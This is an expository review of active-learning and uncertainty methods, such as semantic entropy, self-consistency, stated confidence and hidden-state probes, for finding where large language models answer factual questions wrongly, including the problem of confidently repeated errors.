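# Active learning methods for locating the knowledge boundary of large language models

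## What it means to locate a model's knowledge boundary

A large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue text, answers some questions correctly and others incorrectly, and its wrong answers often read just as well as its right ones. A model's *knowledge boundary* separates the questions it reliably answers correctly from those it does not. Locating that boundary requires checking answers, which takes money or expert time. *Active learning* is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing what to check. Its methods score items by how informative they should be, and the budget goes to the items that score highest.

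An evaluator might have a *pool* of a million possible questions but only enough money to check three hundred. Each check produces a *label*, which is either the correct answer or a trusted judgement of whether the model's answer is right. Whether random selection is good enough depends on how common errors are. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, considered a category that covers one text in a thousand and a budget of 500 labels. A random sample of that size has about a 61% chance of containing no member of the category. Errors can also be very common. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, most of them obscure, and classed 67 to 93% of the facts as unknown, depending on the model and the language. In a pool like that, a few random checks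 are enough to find errors, and the effort goes into finding what the model does know.

### What humans know, what the model holds, what a test can show

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), defines three nested boundaries. It pairs each piece of knowledge *k* with the set *Q* of all question-and-answer pairs that express it, in every possible wording. The universal boundary is the outermost and encloses everything humans know that can be expressed in this form. The parametric boundary encloses the knowledge contained in the model's parameters (the numbers set by training), which means that the model gives the right answer a probability above some threshold ε for at least one wording in *Q*. The outward boundary is the innermost and encloses the knowledge for which the model passes that threshold on every wording that someone has tried.

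Only the outward boundary can be observed, and it depends on how the tester words the questions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give the example of the band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may know where Oasis first played and still fail on "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" A tester who asks only one of these questions may therefore conclude that the model has the fact or that it lacks it, depending on which one they ask. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already argued on these grounds, in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, that a test with one fixed question per fact is unreliable.

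Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 Wikipedia facts. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually reproduce it given the passage it came from, and as known only if the model was usually right on each of four questions, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% without intermediate reasoning. Part of that gap comes from the strict definition, since doing badly on one of the four questions is enough to make a fact "not known". A different kind of test also suggests that models hold facts they fail to recall. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer (a word or a fragment of one) and let them finish. Where the answer was longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. The hint gives away some of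 the answer, so a correction does not prove that the model held the fact. But random first tokens lowered accuracy, and the models' own sampled reasoning also solved most of the errors that the hint corrected.

Aijaz and colleagues, by contrast, interpret their results as a sign of missing knowledge, because for between 91 and 98% of the facts they class as unknown, the model never gave the right answer in eight samples. Their models are smaller than GPT-5 and their facts more obscure, so both findings may well be correct for the models and facts tested. Still, eight samples of one wording cannot rule out that a different wording would have worked. Whether a fact is missing or just hard to retrieve hardly matters to someone deciding whether to trust an answer, but it matters a good deal for the remedy. More training data would help with a fact the model never stored, while a better prompt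 or more reasoning might be enough for one it cannot retrieve.

A label therefore applies to a particular wording of a question, and only indirectly to a fact. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) rephrased each question several times so that an error caused by the wording would not count as a gap. Testing whether a model answers "reliably", as the definition requires, also takes repeated sampling. Aijaz and colleagues call a fact known if at least 75% of eight sampled answers are right, weak if at least 25% are, and unknown otherwise. When they resampled one model's answers for 5,004 facts, 98.9% of the unknown labels and 93.3% of the known ones stayed the same, but only 59.6% of the weak ones did. So the boundary has some width, and a question within it can change category from one test to the next.

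### Wrong, uncertain, unanswerable and ambiguous

An answer is wrong if it doesn't match the facts. A model is more uncertain the more widely it spreads its probability over different answers, or the more its answers vary when someone asks the same question repeatedly. Semantic entropy, a popular measure of uncertainty, counts variation in meaning and ignores variation in phrasing. A model can be uncertain and still be right. It can also give the same wrong answer in every sample, which is called a *self-consistent error*, and measuring the variation in its answers won't detect this.

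An unanswerable question, such as what Cleopatra dreamed on her last night, has no answer that anyone could verify. It lies outside even the universal boundary of Li and colleagues, and a model should decline to answer it. An ambiguous question, such as "When did the war end?", has many right answers until someone specifies which war.

Some researchers define the boundary by uncertainty, which blurs the difference between being uncertain and being wrong. In *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, Wang and Lu (2026) built a system in which one model writes questions for another and is rewarded whenever the entropy of the responses (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) changes sharply. They define a question as within the boundary if the model can answer it confidently and accurately, but their procedure estimates the boundary from entropy alone, so it also counts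 questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly. This may be acceptable for separating answerable from unanswerable questions, a task on which entropy scored best of the eight methods they compared, but it is poorly suited to finding wrong answers.

Statisticians divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mostly on English that has to work in a language with few written sources, where more text in that language would help. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in what is being predicted. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin toss, where no amount of training data will improve on a forecast of 50% heads.

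With language models, much of the aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model may know the answer and still vary its responses because the question is ambiguous or several phrasings are equally correct. A score that measures only variation will send such questions to the expert too, and a verdict on an ambiguous question reveals little about what the model knows. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) treats ambiguity as negligible because it assumes the makers of its test sets have mostly removed it. That is reasonable for a curated benchmark but much less so for questions from real users.

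The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is not fixed either. Someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the toss better than chance, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction only makes sense within a chosen model of the situation. Li and colleagues try to tie the distinction to their boundaries by linking epistemic uncertainty to the parametric boundary, and aleatoric uncertainty to the gap between what the parameters hold and what tests confirm. The Oasis question does not fit this scheme, because it falls into that gap even though it is unambiguous and has exactly one right answer.

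### The active-learning loop

Lewis and Gale described the standard procedure as a loop. An initial classifier scores every unlabelled item in the pool. The procedure selects the few items with the highest priority, a human labels them, and a new classifier trains on everything labelled so far. This repeats until the budget runs out. The score that sets the priority is called the *acquisition function*. In the notation of *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026), a budget of *B* labels and batches of *b* give *B*/*b* rounds. Random sampling is the special case in which every item has the same chance of being selected.

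Lewis and Gale introduced *uncertainty sampling*, which labels the items on which one model is least certain. With two classes, these are the items whose estimated probability is closest to 0.5. On news headlines, Lewis and Gale needed up to 500 times fewer labels than random sampling to train an equally good classifier. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Strubell and Hovy, 2022) describes uncertainty sampling as probably the simplest and most common strategy. *Query by committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed the method of the same name, which trains several models on the same data and labels the item on which they disagree most.

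That success was in training models, and *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of active learning with language models, still states the aim as the best possible performance of the trained model within the labelling budget. Someone who wants to locate a knowledge boundary often cannot or does not want to change the model, because it is the one people will use. The labels then update something else, typically a small predictor of where the fixed model goes wrong.

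The best question to label next depends on whether the goal is to improve the error predictor or to catch errors. Suppose the predictor gives one question a 50% chance of being an error and another a 90% chance. Labeling the 50% question is better for improving the predictor, because its outcome is more uncertain. Labeling the 90% question is better for catching errors. Lewis and Gale called choosing the likeliest candidates relevance sampling. They thought it sensible for someone who wants to see relevant texts, but a weak way to train a classifier. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about measuring a finished model, which requires different selection rules from active learning.

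### Four goals, four samples

"Finding out where the model fails" can mean at least four things. A hypothetical pool of 10,000 questions includes 1,000 about medieval treaties. The model gets 60% of the treaty questions and 5% of the others wrong, which makes 600 errors on treaties and 450 elsewhere, for an overall error rate of 10.5%. The budget is 300 labels.

If the goal is to find as many errors as possible, all 300 labels should go to the treaties, which would yield about 180 errors, compared with about 32 from a random sample. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020) calls this task active search, where only the number of target items found matters. Song and colleagues search 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs this way, moving at each step to paragraphs similar to ones the model has already failed on. The average error rate across models was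 38%, compared with 30% for the same number of questions from AutoBencher, an earlier automatic method.

The treaty sample misses all 450 errors on other subjects, so it fails completely if the goal is to cover all kinds of error. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem for errors that a model makes with high confidence. Its method sorts the data into groups of similar items, then divides the budget between groups that have already yielded errors and groups it has barely sampled. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) similarly draws a topic before a question when it generates new test questions, which keeps it from repeatedly producing the same failure.

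The treaty sample would put the error rate at 60%, when the true rate is 10.5%. A random sample of 300 would give an estimate within about 3.5 percentage points of the true rate 95% of the time. Selective sampling can do somewhat better if each result is weighted to correct for the selection. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reports estimation errors typically 25 to 50% lower than with random sampling. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports saving about 23% of the labels at equal precision. Huang and colleagues report needing 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods, but they use records of how other models scored, which may be missing or a poor match for a new pool of questions.

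The remaining goal is to set a threshold for *abstention*, the point at which the model should decline to answer. This requires labeled questions on both sides of the possible cut-offs, in the proportions in which users will ask them. Someone who tuned the threshold only on questions about treaties would see errors throughout and make the model refuse far too often. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes a threshold to a target error rate, then measures how far the actual rate on other questions differs from it.

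### How to judge a score

Locating the knowledge boundary depends on a score that ranks questions by how suspect the model's answers are. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets three wrong. Score A ranks the answers from most to least suspect and puts the errors in places 1, 3 and 10. Its AUROC is the fraction of the 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one error and one correct answer in which the error ranks higher. The error in place 1 outranks all seven correct answers, the error in place 3 outranks six, and the error in place 10 outranks none, so the AUROC is 13/21, or 0.62. Score B puts the errors in places 3, 5 and 6, where they outrank five, four and four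 correct answers, so its AUROC is also 0.62.

For abstention one needs two further quantities. With *C* correct answers, *E* wrong ones and *N* questions in all, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) writes *coverage* as (*C* + *E*)/*N*, the share of questions the model answers, and *selective risk* as *E*/(*C* + *E*), the share of those answers that are wrong. Now let the model decline the most suspect questions first:

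| Questions answered | Coverage | Selective risk with score A | Selective risk with score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 3/10 = 30% | 3/10 = 30% |
| 7 | 70% | 1/7 = 14% | 2/7 = 29% |
| 4 | 40% | 1/4 = 25% | 0/4 = 0% |

Plotting these pairs for every possible threshold gives what *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) and others call the risk–coverage curve. Score A is better at 70% coverage and score B at 40%, although their AUROC is the same. Score A does worse at 40% because of the error in place 10, a confident mistake that no threshold on A can remove unless the model withholds every answer. Score A is better for a person who can check only three answers for errors, because those checks find two errors with A and one with B.

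Measurements on real models show why the operating point matters. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared a score based on average likelihood with one based on self-verification, in which the same model checks its own answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a user who tolerates a 10% error rate could let the small model Qwen-7B answer fewer than 1% of the questions under the likelihood score and 46% under self-verification. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, self-verification lowered the error at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%, while a score based on summed likelihood lowered it further, to 37.5%.

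## Uncertainty measured from one model's own answers

Uncertainty sampling needs a number for how unsure a model is about each question in the pool. In a multiple-choice test, where the possible answers form a fixed list, the number can come from the probability *P*(*y*|*x*) that the model gives to each answer *y* to a question *x*. UBC's *Active Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives three formulas:

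- Least confidence is 1 − *P*(*y*₁|*x*), where *y*₁ is the most probable answer.
- Margin is *P*(*y*₁|*x*) − *P*(*y*₂|*x*), the gap between the two most probable answers. A small margin means high uncertainty.
- Entropy is −Σ *P*(*y*|*x*) ln *P*(*y*|*x*), summed over all the answers. It is 0 when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer has the same share. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat.

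The formulas can rank questions differently. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.45, 0.05 and 0 to the four options of one question, and 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 to those of another. Margin selects the first question for labelling (0.05 against 0.2) because its top two options are almost equally likely. Least confidence (0.5 against 0.6) and entropy (0.86 against 1.33 nats) select the second. With only two possible answers, all three formulas rank questions in the same order.

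### Why token probabilities suit free text badly

When a model answers in its own words instead of choosing from a list, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. That product is the probability of one exact string, but whether the answer is correct depends on its meaning. Suppose a model always answers that the capital of France is Paris, but writes "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% and "The capital of France is Paris" 20%. The entropy over strings is 1.03 nats, higher than in the first multiple-choice example, even though all three strings give the same answer.

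Length also distorts the measurement. Each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than one, so longer answers look less certain. The usual correction is to average the tokens' log-probabilities instead of adding them up. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this correction in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* but concede that it has little theoretical justification.

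### Semantic entropy, step by step

Farquhar and colleagues compute entropy over the meanings of answers instead of their exact wording. They sample ten answers to the same question at temperature 1, where the model picks tokens roughly in proportion to their probability. They also take one answer at temperature 0.1, which stays close to the model's most likely answer, and grade that answer as right or wrong.

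The procedure then groups the ten samples. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The comparison takes the question into account, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer to "What is the capital of France?" A language model (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments) judges whether one answer entails another. The procedure compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Grouping ten answers takes from nine comparisons, if they all agree, to 45, if they all differ, and each comparison checks entailment in both directions.

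The last step adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group *C* to get *P*(*C*), then computes the entropy over groups, −Σ *P*(*C*) ln *P*(*C*). When a provider does not reveal token probabilities, the share of samples in each group can replace *P*(*C*). Farquhar and colleagues found that this "discrete" version performed about as well.

Suppose the ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. Self-consistency, the share of samples that give the most common answer, is 0.6. The discrete semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90 nats. Ten answers with the same meaning give a self-consistency of 1 and an entropy of 0. Entropy usually falls as self-consistency rises, but self-consistency does not depend on how the minority answers are grouped. Groups of 6 and 4 give an entropy of 0.67, and one group of 6 with four single answers gives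 1.23, but self-consistency is 0.6 in both cases.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of a model's uncertainty. If a model gives a rival answer 10% of the time, ten samples will miss it in 35% of cases, and the entropy may be 0. Small samples also make a model look more consistent than it is, which Nowak (2025) proves for yes-or-no questions in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*. If a model picks "yes" or "no" at random, each answer's share approaches 50% in the long run, but the more common answer in ten samples has an average share of about 62%.

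Nowak also works out how to divide a fixed number of model calls between questions and repeats to estimate average self-consistency. With *m* questions and *n* repeats of each, the expected squared error is at most 1/(8*m*) + 1/(π*n*) + 1/(2*mn*). For 10,000 calls, this bound is lowest at about 63 questions with 160 repeats each. Active learning has a different trade-off because it must score every question it might select, and few testers have the budget to draw 160 samples for each.

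The grouping step also introduces errors. When asked for the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, one model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the procedure put the answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness. For example, "in the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century", so a model that alternates between the two varies in precision but does not contradict itself.

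### Asking the model, or reading its internal state

Sampling ten answers to each of a million questions produces ten million answers before any are checked. Some alternatives require less computation, and others use different information.

One method is to ask the model whether its answer is true. The score, known as P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to the reply "true". In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the prompt lists several sampled answers and then asks about the most likely one, so it doesn't reduce the amount of sampling needed. The prompt also includes up to 20 solved examples marked right or wrong, which require labels.

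To measure stated confidence, the tester gives the model the question and its own answer and asks for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the answer is correct. This takes one short extra call and works with any model that returns text, because it does not require token probabilities.

A probe takes as input the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes while processing text. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear classifiers to predict from one hidden state whether a question has high or low semantic entropy. For the training data, they sampled ten answers per question, computed the entropy, and chose the cut-off between high and low that made the scores within each group as similar as possible. The trained probe needs only one answer per question. It can also use the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model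 starts its answer, with slightly lower accuracy.

Unlike probes trained directly on correctness, entropy probes can be trained without knowing the right answers, which helps at the start of a search, when labels are scarce. The two types of probe ranked errors about equally well on the kinds of question they were trained on. On new kinds of question, the entropy probes scored 2 to 11 points higher in AUROC, on a 100-point scale, but still did worse than methods that draw ten samples.

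Some evidence suggests that these probes detect real uncertainty. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained on such passages. But Kossen and colleagues suspect that the probes' very high scores on the biomedical test set BioASQ came partly from recognising yes-or-no questions, which have low entropy simply because they allow few answers.

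| Score | Work per question | Access to the model | Correctness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 1 answer | Token probabilities | None |
| Self-consistency or discrete semantic entropy | About 10 answers, plus grouping | Text only | None |
| Semantic entropy | About 10 answers, plus grouping | Token probabilities | None |
| P(True), as Farquhar and colleagues ran it | About 10 answers and 1 check | Token probabilities | Up to 20 examples |
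| Stated confidence | 1 answer and 1 short follow-up | Text only | None |
| Semantic entropy probe | 1 answer, or only the question | Hidden states | None |

A tester with access to hidden states could use a probe to narrow a large pool of questions, then draw ten samples only for those that remain. If the model is available only through a provider's interface, the tester usually has to choose between repeated sampling and stated confidence.

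### How well the scores rank errors

Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods on 30 combinations of models and test sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine and simple arithmetic problems. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for both entropy over strings and a probe trained to predict correctness. An AUROC of 0.79 means that a random wrong answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a random correct answer about one time in five. They tested small and medium-sized models from 2023, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

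*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared 16 scores on five newer models. Its test set has 539 factual questions, each in three versions that human annotators checked. One version has a single right answer, one accepts any of several right answers, and one is too vague to answer without clarification. The table gives each model's accuracy on the single-answer version and the AUROC of two scores on the two answerable versions.

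| Model | Accuracy, one right answer | Semantic entropy, one right answer | Semantic entropy, several | Stated confidence, one right answer | Stated confidence, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69% | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 65% | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88% | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
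| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

On questions with one right answer, semantic entropy performs about as well as it did in 2024. Stated confidence varies far more in performance between models. It is the weakest of the 16 scores on the small Llama model and by far the best on GPT-4.1, where it reaches 0.92. That figure is based on a small sample, because GPT-4.1 made only 28 errors on these questions.

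A stronger model's stated confidence is not necessarily the best measure of its uncertainty. *Why Don't You Know?* also tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which reason before answering, and scored uncertainty measures on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one. On single-answer questions, stated confidence scored 0.63 for GPT-5.4 and 0.48 for GPT-5.6, while the best measure based on the similarity of repeated samples scored 0.75 and 0.62. For GPT-4.1, stated confidence did better, scoring 0.86 against 0.47 for the best similarity-based measure.

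The best way to use the samples also depends on the model. Counting the distinct meanings among them was the weakest score for GPT-4.1 on single-answer questions, with an AUROC of 0.62. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), the same count reached 0.81 on one test set with the very small model Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 0.67 for the probability of the answer. The count is less informative for a strong model that nearly always gives one answer, because it rarely varies. To find out which score suits a given model, a tester will have to label at least some randomly chosen questions.

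### Ding's audit of self-consistency

Agreement between samples can be a much poorer guide to correctness on harder questions. Self-consistency began as a way to raise accuracy by majority vote, and *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examines its use as a measure of confidence. In the study, 53 students in a graduate computer science course drew 265,000 samples from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Both require reasoning as well as recall, so the results apply only partly to a search for missing facts.

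Ding measured the rank correlation between self-consistency and whether the majority answer was right. A value of 1 would mean that the two orderings match perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. More self-consistent answers therefore tended to be right more often in every combination, but the correlation was lowest for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, which had the highest average self-consistency.

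On 77% of its GPQA results, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement cases (95% confidence interval 40 to 56%), compared with 52% of all its GPQA results, so keeping only the high-agreement answers hardly lowered the error rate. The filter worked better for GPT-4.1 mini with a prompt to reason step by step, where high-agreement answers were wrong 28% of the time, compared with 42% overall.

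Students who worked on the same question wrote their own prompts, so Ding could check whether the confident errors depended on the wording. Many did not, since on 28% of the GPQA questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tested the question. Some of these errors may reflect faults in the test, as Ding found that a minority of questions looked ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key.

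On multiple-choice questions, a model's repeated answers may agree more on a letter than on the content of an option. Ding took 48 GPQA questions whose right answers were spread equally across A, B, C and D, and shuffled the options in two random ways. The majority answer had the same content across the orderings for only 35% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whichever option was there. Accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, but with so few questions these drops are uncertain. Some of the agreement on GPQA therefore reflects the position of the options, a problem that free-text questions do not have.

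Ding also tested three Claude models on the 48 questions, with ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the most consistent answers, reaching 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, but 36% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate overall (63% against 58%), and only 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Agreement correlated with correctness at 0.74 for Sonnet and 0.44 for Opus. The pattern resembles the one for GPT-4.1 and mini, but the test was small, and Ding could not control the temperature or stop the Claude models from reasoning internally. The Claude models also often chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1, so methods that rely on agreement between models may miss such errors.

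The main weakness of the audit is that nobody recorded which versions of the models the students used, or when. Ding therefore reran the comparison of GPT-4.1 and mini with logged versions from April 2025, taking 20 samples on each of the 48 questions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent, reaching 80% agreement on 81% of the questions against 63% for mini, but both were right 48% of the time, which supports the finding that GPT-4.1's extra agreement brought no extra accuracy. Agreement again correlated less with correctness for GPT-4.1 (0.35 against 0.41), but the gap was well within chance. The claim that agreement is worse at ranking errors for GPT-4.1 therefore still rests mainly on the unlogged data.

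Stated confidence and P(True) did no better than self-consistency on these questions. For GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for self-consistency, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), all with wide margins of error. Agreement between answers was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A simulated rule that stopped once a consensus had formed needed 20 samples on average instead of 50 and left the error rate unchanged, which would reduce the sampling needed to score a large pool.

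### Spread of answers and chance of error

All the scores based on repeated sampling measure how widely a model's answers spread. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, work out when that spread can stand in for the chance of error. They compare the model's distribution over answers, *p*, with a true distribution, *p*\*, and split the total uncertainty in two:

total uncertainty = *H*(*p*\*) + KL(*p*\*‖*p*)

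The aleatoric part, *H*(*p*\*), is the entropy of the true answers. The epistemic part, which a tester wants to find, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

If a question has exactly one right answer, *H*(*p*\*) is 0 and the epistemic part is −ln *p*(right answer). High entropy then guarantees a large epistemic part, because when a model's probability is spread widely, no answer, including the right one, has a large share. In the example with groups of 6, 3 and 1, the right answer has a share of at most 0.6.

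Low entropy offers no such guarantee, because a self-consistent error also has an entropy of 0. Tomov and colleagues prove only that confident errors must be rare for a model that does well on average. Their bound weakens as the model's average loss rises, so it rules out few confident errors in a pool of obscure questions that the model mostly gets wrong. Someone looking for errors might choose such a pool.

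High entropy does not guarantee error either when a question has several right answers. Tomov and colleagues use the question "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", which can be correctly answered with heat, fuel or oxygen. A model that gives these answers in 4, 3 and 3 of ten samples has a self-consistency of 0.4 and a semantic entropy of 1.09 nats. Both scores rank this question as more suspect than the one with groups of 6, 3 and 1, yet all ten answers are right. Tomov and colleagues also prove that no formula that uses only *p* can tell whether a spread of answers reflects several right answers or the model's errors, because any spread matches some possible truth perfectly and misses another badly.

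The tests covered six models. On TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer, semantic entropy correctly ordered pairs of questions by epistemic uncertainty 73 to 91% of the time. On a set of questions with several valid answers, it did so 52 to 59% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Probes on hidden states, trained to predict epistemic uncertainty directly, scored 56 to 65%.

These figures exaggerate the problem for someone who only wants to find wrong answers. Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distribution from how often facts appear together in Wikipedia, and they counted any departure from it as error. Their measure therefore assigns a large error to a model that always answers "oxygen", even though that answer is never wrong. *Why Don't You Know?* graded each answer as right or wrong and found a milder effect that varied by model. As the table above shows, allowing several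 right answers hardly changed the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B, but lowered it by 0.20 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.11 for GPT-4.1. This is possibly because a small model often knows only one of the valid answers and repeats it, while a larger model knows several and alternates between them. If so, the problem will grow as models improve.

Ambiguous questions can have the same effect. If a model answers "When did the war end?" with 1918 in five samples and 1945 in the other five, its self-consistency is 0.5 and its entropy 0.69 nats, even though neither answer is wrong. However, models often settle on one reading. When *Why Don't You Know?* removed the context that made its questions clear, the five models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time, and their uncertainty scores were lower than on questions they got wrong. *MAQA* (2024) likewise found that ambiguous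 questions lowered AUROC much less than questions with several valid answers. An ambiguous question may therefore waste a label if the model alternates between readings, or go unnoticed if it doesn't.

Some researchers try to measure the sources of spread separately. For each question, *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) computes semantic entropy three times, across paraphrases, across several variants of the model and across repeated samples. This multiplies the computation, and the three results overlap, since an ambiguous question can also make repeated samples vary more. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues for measuring ambiguity by the spread of possible readings of the question rather than the spread of answers. That would catch an ambiguous question even when the model always picks the same reading, but it does not address clear questions with several right answers.

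A tester who controls the question pool can avoid much of the difficulty by rewriting each question to have only one right answer. *Why Don't You Know?* built its single-answer questions this way, using GPT-5 for the rewriting. Human annotators then checked every question and answer with a web search, which is practical for 539 questions but not for a million.

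## Errors that a model repeats with confidence

Rewriting a question so that it has only one right answer removes a harmless source of variation, but it doesn't help detect wrong answers that never vary. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked a model three times, "What sport does Masahito Noto play?" It answered "baseball" each time, but Noto plays football. A search guided by agreement between samples would rank this question among the least suspect in the pool and would probably never select it for labeling.

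Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define such self-consistent errors precisely in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They take the model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, and draw 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. The error is self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and all 15 samples have the same meaning, judged by the mutual entailment test that semantic entropy uses. If any sample differs, they call the error inconsistent.

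Whether an error meets this definition depends partly on the temperature. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) resampled 1,000 errors that two small models had made with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The models repeated the wrong answer 83 to 87% of the time at temperature 0.5, but only 44 to 50% of the time at temperature 1, the setting that Farquhar and colleagues used for semantic entropy. Even so, a higher temperature hardly helped to tell these errors from correct answers, as the AUROC of self-consistency never rose above 0.55.

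### Why more samples do not help

Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.95. Ten samples will all agree on it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). This falls to 46% with 15 samples and 8% with 50, so a tester who draws many samples will usually see some disagreement. But the extra samples only improve the estimate of the 95%. On another question, the same model may give the right answer with probability 0.95. If the remaining 5% always goes to a single rival answer, the semantic entropy of both questions converges to about 0.20 nats, and no number of samples will distinguish them.

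This arithmetic treats each sample as an independent draw from fixed answer probabilities. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. For each question, they used some runs to estimate how often the model chose each wrong answer, simulated independent votes with those probabilities, and compared the results with the remaining runs. For five open models on GPQA Diamond and AIME, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement behind wrong majorities. For GPT-4.1, using the data from Ding's audit, it reproduced 81 to 93% on GPQA and 59 to 78% on AIME. Letting the probabilities vary from run to run more than accounted for the rest. Such variation is plausible because Ding's students wrote their own prompts.

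### How common these errors are

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors for nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore misses a greater share of the errors that larger models make.

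That share also varies a lot between models of similar size. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) drew eight answers to each of a set of financial questions. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate of the three models tested, at 70%, but 19% of all its answers were wrong and unanimous, which is nearly two-thirds of its errors. Llama-3.1-8B was right 60% of the time, but 5% of its answers were unanimous errors, or about one error in eight. Darshan and colleagues used a looser criterion, counting errors where at least two of three samples gave the same wrong answer. These made up 16% to 77% of all errors, depending on the model and the test set.

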